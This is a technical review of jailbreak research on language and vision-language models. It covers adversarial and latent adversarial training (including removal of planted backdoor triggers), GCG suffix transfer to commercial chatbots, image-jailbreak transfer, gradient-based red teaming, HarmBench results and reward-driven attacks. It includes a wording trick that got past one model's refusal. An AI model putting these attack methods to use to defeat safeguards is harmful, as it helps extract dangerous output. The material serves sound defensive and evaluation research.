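Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on clean pictures. It can also make chatbots less useful, but the usual tests make this easy to overlook. Safety tests include the chat template, the fixed markers that format text as a conversation, while standard knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, usually leave it out. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a conversation and still score well on the knowledge test.

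Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones and gave them to the models with the chat template. The R2D2 model had learned to refuse that style of sentence, so it refused many of the requests, including "Tell me a story", but would answer "Could you please tell me a story?" The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer. On the standard tests without the chat template, CAT's scores fell slightly more than R2D2's.

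A developer can trade robustness against usefulness by changing the size of the embedding attack used in training. Across seven versions of Gemma, training against larger attacks produced models that were more robust and less useful. The version trained against the largest attacks was very hard to attack but no longer useful, while the one trained against the smallest was slightly more useful than the original and less robust.

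### Attacks on inner layers

A developer can also apply the attack inside the network, after some of its layers have processed the text. This is latent adversarial training, and its general form is:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\Big(f_{>l}\big(f_{\le l}(x_i)+\delta_i\big),\, y_i\Big)$$

The first l layers turn the input into internal vectors, the attack changes those vectors, and the remaining layers produce the output. Casper and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and in some cases it helped remove hidden triggers that poisoned training data had planted in language models. Their attack only made the correct output less likely, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues aimed theirs at a particular harmful reply, which is closer to what a jailbreaker wants.

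Attacking a later layer can save time because the gradient passes through fewer layers. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, looked for the best layer to attack. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe the vectors it produces for real data. If this number is small compared with the number of entries in each vector, changing a vector is more likely to produce one unlike any that real data produces. A common hypothesis is that training on such vectors improves robustness, while training on vectors that resemble those from real data improves accuracy.

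In encoders such as BERT, which process text but don't generate it, the last layer had the lowest intrinsic dimension. Training against attacks on that layer took 25% to 33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training and made BERT 8.6 to 28.8 percentage points more robust on three classification tasks. When used as a safety filter, a model trained this way detected 97% to 100% of harmful prompts generated with GCG.

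The pattern may also explain why adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate but often does not harm text classifiers. In image models, the first layer had the lowest intrinsic dimension, so standard adversarial training attacks the vectors most likely to end up far from real data. The first layer also had the lowest intrinsic dimension in the models behind chatbots, including Llama-2 and Mistral, so for those models the method is the same as standard adversarial training and saves no time. It can still protect the encoders that filter prompts or search documents for a chatbot.

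### From small vector changes to new wording

A change limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length is usually too small to reach any other token. In the toy example, tokens A and B are 1.41 apart, so an attack that starts at A with a limit of 0.1 would stay close to A. A model that resisted every allowed change to the embeddings therefore might not resist even one swapped token, let alone a 20-token suffix. Xhonneux and colleagues still found better resistance to GCG, but this is an experimental result for the models they tested and may not extend to other attacks.

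They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested that developers could use the continuous attack, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four data points, all versions of Gemma. This result supports using embedding attacks to compare versions of one model during development, but it is weak evidence for skipping tests with real text.

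PEO makes small changes to the embeddings of the request, which is almost exactly what CAT and CAPO train against. Li and colleagues attacked only ordinary models, so their results don't show whether this training would stop PEO. PEO also penalizes large changes instead of setting a fixed limit as the training attacks do, and it can take many more steps than the ten used in training.

Robustness to human attackers looks weaker. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with the R2D2 model and their own, the models would refuse a command but often accept the same request in a different style, and this included harmful requests. The R2D2 model refused to explain how to build a bomb when told to, but complied when the request began with "Could you please". A person can find that change of wording in minutes without a gradient. GCG would be unlikely to find it, because it changes only the suffix after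 the request. Training on more varied requests might fix this particular weakness.

Some researchers use continuous vectors for defence without retraining the model. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small added network that reads the chatbot's internal representation of a request and inserts one extra vector halfway through the processing. The network learns to produce vectors that make the chatbot refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. Obidov and colleagues tested it on GCG, GBDA, PEZ, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks, and reported that it outperformed defences that add the same text or vectors to every request. An attacker with the weights could still include the network in the gradient calculation and search for a prompt that defeats both the chatbot and the network.

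## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

An attacker with only chat access to a model must compute gradient attacks on a surrogate model and rely on them to transfer. How well they transfer varies greatly with the kind of attack. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes computed on small open models also worked on several commercial chatbots. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that an image that jailbroke one almost never worked on another. Transfer had seemed likely because such images are so easy to compute.

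### Transfer between image classifiers

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found very small perturbations that could each make a classifier mislabel most natural images. The same perturbations also worked well on other networks.

But attacks often fail to transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 transfer attacks and compares them under the same conditions. The attacks altered 1,000 photographs, with the classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each classifier mislabelled. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which have a quite different design.

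| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

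Ten plain steps fool the surrogate almost every time, yet they transfer less well than a single step that fools it only half the time. The extra steps apparently exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Methods designed for transfer try to avoid this. Momentum, for example, replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1}$$

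At each step, the program multiplies the running total, g, by μ and adds the new gradient, scaled so that the sizes of its entries add up to 1. It then moves the pixels according to the sign of g. Directions that persist build up in the total, and those that keep reversing cancel out. Variance tuning also uses gradients at slightly different versions of the picture.

In all these rates, any wrong label counts as a success. Forcing an unseen model to choose a particular label is harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for it instead of 10. A jailbreak is more like this harder task, because the attacker wants a particular kind of reply.

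### GCG suffixes on commercial chatbots

To find suffixes that transfer, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on several models at once. The search minimises the sum of the token-forcing losses over all the models m and all the requests xᵢ:

$$L(s) = \sum_m \sum_i L_m(x_i \,\Vert\, s,\; y_i)$$

Here s is the suffix and yᵢ is the agreeable opening for request i. Adding the gradients is simple if the models share a tokeniser, because each entry then refers to the same token in every model. The researchers used two sizes of Vicuna, and for one suffix they added two sizes of Guanaco, another family of chatbots built on LLaMA. They optimised on 25 requests and tested the suffixes on 388 others. The table gives success rates in percent.

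| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
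| Any of these four attacks works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row allows up to four attempts per request, and the paper's text gives slightly higher figures for it, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies each time and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so the PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others.

When Zou and colleagues ran their tests, a few strings computed on freely available models were enough to get harmful replies from leading commercial products. Developers have since replaced all five models. Zou and colleagues also expected the published examples to stop working, because they had informed the companies before publication.

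The rates may also be partly due to the choice of surrogate. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers tend to transfer better when one model has been trained on another's outputs. Zou and colleagues thought this might explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable and Claude 2 so resistant, and suggested testing the idea by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4.

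A long search could also make a suffix transfer worse. In the run on four models, success against the commercial chatbots rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. The suffix had begun to fit the surrogates too closely, as happened with the ten-step image attack.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, disputed the broader claim that such suffixes work on most models. They tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. A model's resistance depended strongly on its safety training. Models trained by preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes RLHF, were extremely hard to jailbreak, while models fine-tuned on example replies were significantly less robust. A later version is more neutrally titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer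 in Large Language Models*.

The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. Zou and colleagues' own success rates ranged from 2.1% on Claude 2 to 86.6% on GPT-3.5, so transfer was far from universal. Their surrogates were also fine-tuned models, so success on Vicuna was not good evidence about a chatbot with more thorough safety training. Their results are more difficult to reconcile with the claim that preference-optimised models are extremely hard to jailbreak. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat with RLHF, yet a suffix computed on that model still worked on 84% of new requests.

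### One image, forty models

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that could each jailbreak many vision-language models, as GCG suffixes had done with chatbots. They mainly used Prismatic, a collection of open models that combine a few vision encoders and language models in many different ways. In each model, a small network called the connector joins the vision encoder to the language model. They also built 18 more models around newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma.

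The researchers started with random noise or a photograph and adjusted the 512-by-512-pixel image to make harmful answers to a whole set of requests more likely. To check that the results did not depend on the requests, they repeated the experiment with three sets: AdvBench, an edited selection of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and about 60,000 requests written by Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus also rated how harmful and how useful the replies were, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100%. They had also tried the HarmBench classifier and Meta's LlamaGuard 2 as judges, but the verdicts often differed from the researchers' own judgments.

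In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, every image jailbroke the model it had been computed for, usually in fewer than 500 steps of the search. The images also worked on requests that the search had not used, but they had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder, the same language model or similar safety training.

Using several surrogates didn't help either. The researchers computed three images, each on a different group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Surprisingly, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

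The exceptions were all among models that were nearly identical. The table compares the average ratings, which were about 87.5% on the attacked model.

| Target model | Rating under attack | Rating without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | 40–60% | About 15% |
| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40% | About 30% |
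| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained alone first | No transfer | Not applicable |

Transfer weakened gradually as the model underwent further ordinary training, with no attempt at defence. An image computed after one pass through the data still worked fairly well after 1.25 or 1.5 passes, less well after two, and barely after three.

Attacking more near-copies improved the results. When the researchers computed an image on eight near-copies of a target, it worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. Only the model with the separately trained connector still resisted. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but someone attacking a product built on a known open model might.

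Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned the result because Niu and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and didn't report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the published example prompts to the same target model without an image, the model produced almost the same harmful reply.

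Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the resources to try more sophisticated attacks, and that limitation matters because, on classifiers, methods designed for transfer did several times better than plain gradient steps.

They suggested that images may fail to transfer because the search has too many to choose from. There are about 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size they used, vastly more than there are 20-token suffixes, so there may always be one that works on the eight chosen models without exploiting anything they share with other models.

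### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, arguing that transfer depends on where the attack takes place. A data-space attack changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. A representation-space attack changes the numbers that a particular model computes from its input. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks can do so only if the two models' representations line up.

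They illustrate this with a pair of simple networks. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output by multiplying these numbers by weights w and adding up the results, so f(x) = w · φ(x). The second computes the same output but arranges the information differently. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel:

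$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

This is true for every input, including an altered input x + δ. Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds δ to the second network's representation, the output becomes:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta\big) = f(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The same attack changes the first network's output by w · δ. It changes the second network's output by the same amount only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, which is not true for most matrices Q.

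Suppose the first network represents an input as (1, 3) and has weights (2, 0), so it outputs 2. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (3, 1), with weights (0, 2), and also outputs 2. If an attacker adds 0.5 to the first number in each representation, the first network's output rises to 3 but the second's stays at 2, because its weight on that number is zero. If the attacker instead changes the input so that the first network's representation becomes (1.5, 3), the second's becomes (3, 1.5), and both outputs rise to 3.

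To estimate how much harm usually transfers, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging δ of a given length points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio, which is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is then:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. Half the time R is negative, which means that the attack pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted. When H is large, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so R is close to zero. Its average size, and a limit on the chance that it reaches some value t, are:

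$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the average size of R is the square root of 2/(π × 4,096), or about 1.2%. The table compares this with the averages for smaller representations.

| Dimensions H | Average size of the transfer ratio | Chance of a ratio of at least 10% in either direction |
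|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.0% | At most 56% |
| 1,024 | 2.5% | At most 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | At most 3 in a billion |

Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, H, but in their formulas only the chance of strong transfer falls that fast. The average harm falls as one over the square root of H, so quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves it.

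The derivation better explains why representation-space attacks fail than why data-space attacks succeed. It assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, so data-space attacks transfer perfectly by definition. Real networks mostly agree on ordinary inputs but may well disagree on adversarial ones. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, ResNet-50 mislabelled nearly all of the pictures produced by a plain ten-step attack, while ViT mislabelled only 7.5% of them.

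### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether the distinction holds in practice. They trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR10, each from different random starting weights. Each was about 95% accurate. They then took 20 images of one class and computed a single change that would make a classifier assign them all to another chosen class.

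Adversarial changes to the pixels fooled other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Changes to the output of an inner layer still fooled the attacked classifiers but usually failed on the others. Changes at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that point. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference.

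This was a favourable test for pixel attacks, because the classifiers shared a design and their training data. The attacks could also change each pixel value by up to a set limit, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 would have allowed any picture, including one of the target class.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt can only be tried on models whose vectors have the same length, so they sorted eight models into three groups by vector length. They optimised a prefix of 80 vectors on one model and tried it on the others in its group, repeating each attack five times. The prefixes rarely made the other models' replies more harmful. However, the optimisation was unstable and sometimes failed even on the model it was run on, so the failures to transfer are harder to interpret.

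The researchers then tested whether soft prompts transfer between models whose representations are similar. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models including the original. Soft prompts consistently transferred between these models, often with no loss of strength.

Gupta and colleagues measured how closely two models' internal vectors align by giving both models the same 100 texts and comparing the vectors. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.9 for pairs of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

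They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gave less clear results:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

K contains the dot products between the first model's vectors for every pair of texts, and L contains the same for the second model. The fine-tuned models all scored above 0.99, but some independent pairs also reached or came very close to 0.99. The derivation helps explain this. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so the two networks in the derivation would score exactly 1 even though representation-space attacks hardly transfer between them. CKA is therefore a poor predictor of whether such an attack will transfer, and cosine similarity looks more useful.

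For the last comparison, Gupta and colleagues returned to the Prismatic models, on which image jailbreaks had failed. They used GCG to compute a text suffix on two of these models at a time and then tried it on 14 others, without giving any of them an image. Every suffix transferred to at least some models, but the same suffix could succeed on all requests to one model and none to another. Transfer tended to be stronger between models whose language models came from the same family, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

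Adversarial text therefore transferred in a setting where adversarial images had not. But without images, these systems are fine-tuned language models, and some of them had started from the same or closely related weights. Part of the transfer may have come from this similarity rather than from text being shared data.

### Is a picture data or a representation?

Gupta and colleagues' explanation depends on treating a picture as an attack on the model's representation. They reason that text is the language model's native input, while the connector turns a picture into vectors arranged in a way specific to that system. They say a picture disturbs the language model's internal activity, much as a brain implant would disturb a brain's.

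They found some evidence that the connector is the obstacle. When they gave different systems the same 100 photographs, the connectors' output vectors were not similar for any pair of systems. In systems that shared a language model, the representations had become very similar again by the model's last layer. The researchers then optimised the vectors that enter the language model instead of the pixels, and these attacks did transfer. These results fit Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that an image never transferred to a model whose connector had been trained separately.

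However, a picture file, like a text string, is the same for every model that receives it. An attack that changes pixels changes the input x, so it is a data-space attack by Gupta and colleagues' definition. Their derivation implies that it would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that compute the same function. If it fails to transfer, the models must respond differently to that picture, and the derivation does not explain why they should differ more on pictures than on text. Text also passes through an embedding layer specific to each model, yet suffixes sometimes transfer.

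A more defensible version of the explanation is that attacks transfer to the extent that models respond similarly to unusual inputs. Language models learn from huge, largely overlapping collections of text, while a connector learns from far fewer examples and so may treat strange pictures differently from other connectors. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe these systems' handling of images as brittle. This version also explains why pixel attacks transfer well between classifiers that share a design and training data, but less well from ResNet-50 to a transformer.

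Results from Meta's Chameleon don't fit the original explanation well. Chameleon turns images into tokens, so they enter its language model in much the same form as text, but Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between Chameleon models. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the models represent images too differently for the jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not test this.

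In their experiments, a soft prompt of 80 free vectors transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model, even though it gave the search an enormous number of possibilities. This is evidence against too much freedom being the whole explanation for poor transfer. Freedom may still make transfer worse when models differ, since it lets the search exploit something that only the surrogates share.

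Some image attacks on vision-language models do transfer, according to the papers that Gupta and colleagues review. Some use pictures with meaningful content, such as a harmful request written out in the image, which any model that can read text can interpret. Qi and colleagues' images made other models' replies more toxic in general but did not reliably make those models follow harmful instructions. Other attacks, including a 2025 attack by Hu and colleagues on black-box models, compute a picture for a particular output instead of one that works for every request. Schaeffer and colleagues had attempted something harder, a single picture that would make an unseen model follow any harmful instruction. It is still unclear which of these differences matters most for transfer.

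Vision-language models might also become less resistant to transferred attacks as they improve. Some researchers argue that larger models have more similar representations, whatever their design. If so, even attacks on representations could begin to transfer between independently developed systems. Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether representations are more similar among larger models than among smaller ones.

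## Gradient search as a red-teaming tool

GCG is an awkward tool for red teaming, even for a developer that has the model's weights, because it optimizes for one fixed opening phrase, while a red team wants evidence that the model will produce something harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives an example in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. This was a nearly perfect result by GCG's own measure, but the model completed the reply harmlessly. GCG can also discard a prompt that would have produced a harmful reply, because that reply begins with different words.

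### Sending the gradient through a safety classifier

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, replaced the target phrase with a safety classifier. Their method, GBRT, doesn't start from a particular harmful request. Like Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning, it looks for any prompt that draws an unsafe reply. The calculation is:

$$\tilde x = G(x), \qquad \tilde y = G\big(p_{\text{LM}}(\tilde x)\big), \qquad L = p_{\text{safe}}(\tilde x, \tilde y)$$

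Here x holds the probability of every token at each position of the prompt, and G is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which turns these probabilities into a noisy mixture of tokens, as in GBDA. The model takes the mixed prompt and generates its reply one position at a time. Picking a single token at each position would block the gradient, so GBRT applies the same trick to the reply and feeds each mixture back into the model. The classifier takes the mixed prompt and the mixed reply and returns the probability that the reply is safe, which is the loss. The gradient runs back through the classifier and every step of the reply to the prompt's probabilities. GBRT updates only these probabilities and keeps the weights of the model and the classifier frozen. At the end, it takes the most probable token at each position of the prompt.

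The classifier sometimes rated a harmless reply as unsafe because the prompt was offensive, so Wichers and colleagues tried a reply-only version, which replaces the prompt with the word "Hi" in the classifier's input. To get more readable prompts, they tried a realism version, which penalises tokens to which a language model assigns low probability, and a generator version, which fine-tunes a language model to write the prompts.

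The target, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's chatbot model LaMDA, also served as the classifier during the search. Each method produced 200 six-token prompts, and a larger classifier judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of the 200 prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe reply. Overlap measures how much wording the prompts share, so a lower score means more varied prompts. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

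| Method | Judged on reply alone | Judged on prompt and reply | Same, by the search's own classifier | Overlap | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 12 | 33 | 71 | 0.24 | 1.73 |
| GBRT, realism | 62 | 86 | 94 | 0.08 | 2.29 |
| GBRT, reply-only | 57 | 42 | 24 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| GBRT, generator | 19 | 20 | 22 | 0.24 | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.35 | 5.00 |
| Prompts written by people | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | Not rated |

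The first row shows the danger of optimising against a classifier. Plain GBRT scored 71% on the classifier it was attacking, but only 12% when the larger classifier judged only the replies, no better than reinforcement learning. Many of its apparent successes were therefore mistakes by the first classifier. The search also drifted into German, probably because the classifier was trained mostly on English and made more mistakes in German. Every prompt from the generator version was in German.

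The realism version had the highest success rates, but its prompts were highly toxic, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. The prompts from reinforcement learning were perfectly coherent and not toxic at all, and about one in nine still drew an unsafe reply. A developer worried about ordinary users may learn more from these prompts, but they were repetitive. When Wichers and colleagues sampled 400 instead of 200, unique successes rose only from 22 to 24. The two approaches also produced different-looking prompts, so the researchers suggest using both.

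On a version of LaMDA with extra safety training, plain GBRT still succeeded with 18% to 20% of its prompts, compared with at most 1% for reinforcement learning. At least some of these successes were replies containing an antisemitic typographical symbol, which the researchers counted as unsafe although the classifier did not recognise it. The comparison may also favour GBRT because the researchers ran 500 to 1,000 tuning trials for each version of it but tried only 40 settings for reinforcement learning, whose training runs took far longer.

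The prompts were useful for repairing the model. After Wichers and colleagues trained LaMDA on 224 of the most successful ones, the success rate of GBRT's reply-only version fell from 57% to 10%. They tested the repaired model only with GBRT's own searches, so it may not be any safer against other attacks.

### Eighteen attacks on the same requests

GBRT reports whatever failures it finds, whereas most other automated attacks start from a specific harmful request. This makes those attacks easier to compare, but by early 2024 researchers were using at least nine different test set-ups. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences under a single set of rules.

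HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. Another 100 come with supporting text, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead by email. These contextual requests are harder to satisfy with a search engine. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 of them and found no answers, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench. Models also complied with contextual requests more often than with standard ones.

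A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it makes mistakes, such as errors in malicious code. This keeps a model's safety separate from its competence. Vague replies and replies that only discuss the request don't count. The rule is stricter for copyright requests, where the model must reproduce the protected text.

To apply these rules, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. The classifier agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set, while a check for refusal phrases agreed on 70%. They also fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens, because changing it could alter the success rate by up to 30% when measured with a phrase check.

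The published averages cover different models for different attacks, because GCG can't run on commercial models and needed too much compute for two of the largest open ones. The averages below are recalculated for the 19 open models on which every listed method ran. TAP works like PAIR but explores several rewrites at once. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 19 open models | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Orca 2 7B | R2D2 model |
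|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.3 | 32.5 | 65.5 | 46.0 | 5.5 |
| TAP prompts computed on GPT-4 | 53.6 | 7.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| AutoDAN | 52.3 | 0.5 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 17.0 |
| TAP | 51.2 | 9.3 | 51.0 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| PAIR | 45.7 | 9.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 48.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.7 | 15.3 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 34.0 | 0.8 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 13.6 |
| GBDA | 29.8 | 1.4 | 19.0 | 36.1 | 0.2 |
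| PEZ | 29.0 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 2.9 |
| The plain request | About 29 | 0.8 | 24.3 | About 39 | 14.2 |

GCG ranked first, but only one to three points ahead of three methods that don't use gradients. PEZ and GBDA, which also use gradients, did about as well as making the request directly. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues used the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker in most of the methods based on language models, and these methods might have done better with a stronger attacker.

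No method worked best on every model, partly because developers had trained their models against different attacks. Llama 2's manual red teaming probably explains why AutoDAN, which starts from human-written jailbreaks, almost never worked on it. GCG's gibberish, which is unlike anything a human tester would write, succeeded on about a third of requests. By contrast, the R2D2 model resisted GCG but complied with most of TAP's fluent requests. Orca 2's developers hadn't specifically trained it for safety, so it often complied even with the plain request.

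Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 30.0% with 13 billion and 37.5% with 70 billion. The drop that Cakar and colleagues saw in Gemma 3 was between much smaller models, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and may not continue at larger sizes.

These scores are for models from 2023 and early 2024, which developers have since replaced. Researchers still use HarmBench in 2026, but largely to compare attacks on old open models, where little room for improvement remains. In Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, a new attack succeeds on every test request against three of five such models. Researchers can't use the benchmark to distinguish a good attack from a better one when success rates are that high, and they learn little about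 current products from the result.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

The version of GCG that led HarmBench's ranking still optimised for a fixed opening to the model's reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* keeps the search but changes its objective. The attack samples replies from the model, a judge gives each a reward between 0 and 1 for harmfulness, and the search looks for the prompt with the highest expected reward. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, this is the same as maximising the chance of a harmful reply.

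Sampling a reply blocks the gradient, as it does in GBRT. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, avoids differentiating through the sampling. For K sampled replies, the gradient is roughly:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big)\,\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

The bracket is each reply's reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose three replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their brackets are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The judge only has to output a number, whereas the classifier in GBRT must be differentiable and accept mixtures of tokens as input.

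At first, a well-trained model refuses every time, so all the rewards are close to zero and the samples offer little guidance. The attack therefore adds the usual agreeable opening to the sampled replies. Once the model has produced a harmful reply, the attack keeps that too and steers towards it. In one run on Llama 3 8B, a randomly sampled reply was harmful at step 7, and the model's most likely reply was also harmful by step 17.

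The table gives success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The GCG gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same classifier supplied the reward and scored the final replies. Mazeika and colleagues had forbidden this and released a second classifier for use during the search. The PGD experiments used that second classifier, and their gains on the two Llama models were smaller. Even so, the two classifiers are not fully independent, since the first also made 26 of the second's 51 errors on human-labelled replies. But success rates rose for both attacks on every model, and the researchers saw no systematic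 scoring errors in a random sample of successful attacks.

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the reward version on 23%. The paper's abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already worked against the undefended model. For those requests, the search started from the undefended model's harmful reply.

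### What the gradient adds

On Llama 3 8B, the *REINFORCE* experiments separately varied how GCG proposes token swaps and how it chooses among them. Under any given selection rule, proposals from the gradient did better than random ones. But random proposals selected by reward beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so the selection rule mattered more than the gradient.

Nurlanov and colleagues developed RAILS, a method that doesn't use gradients. At each step, it swaps tokens at random and keeps the best of about a thousand candidates. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. They compared it with GCG on Llama 2 7B, giving each method a 20-token suffix and 250,000 runs of the model.

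| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS, random search only | 42% ± 4 |
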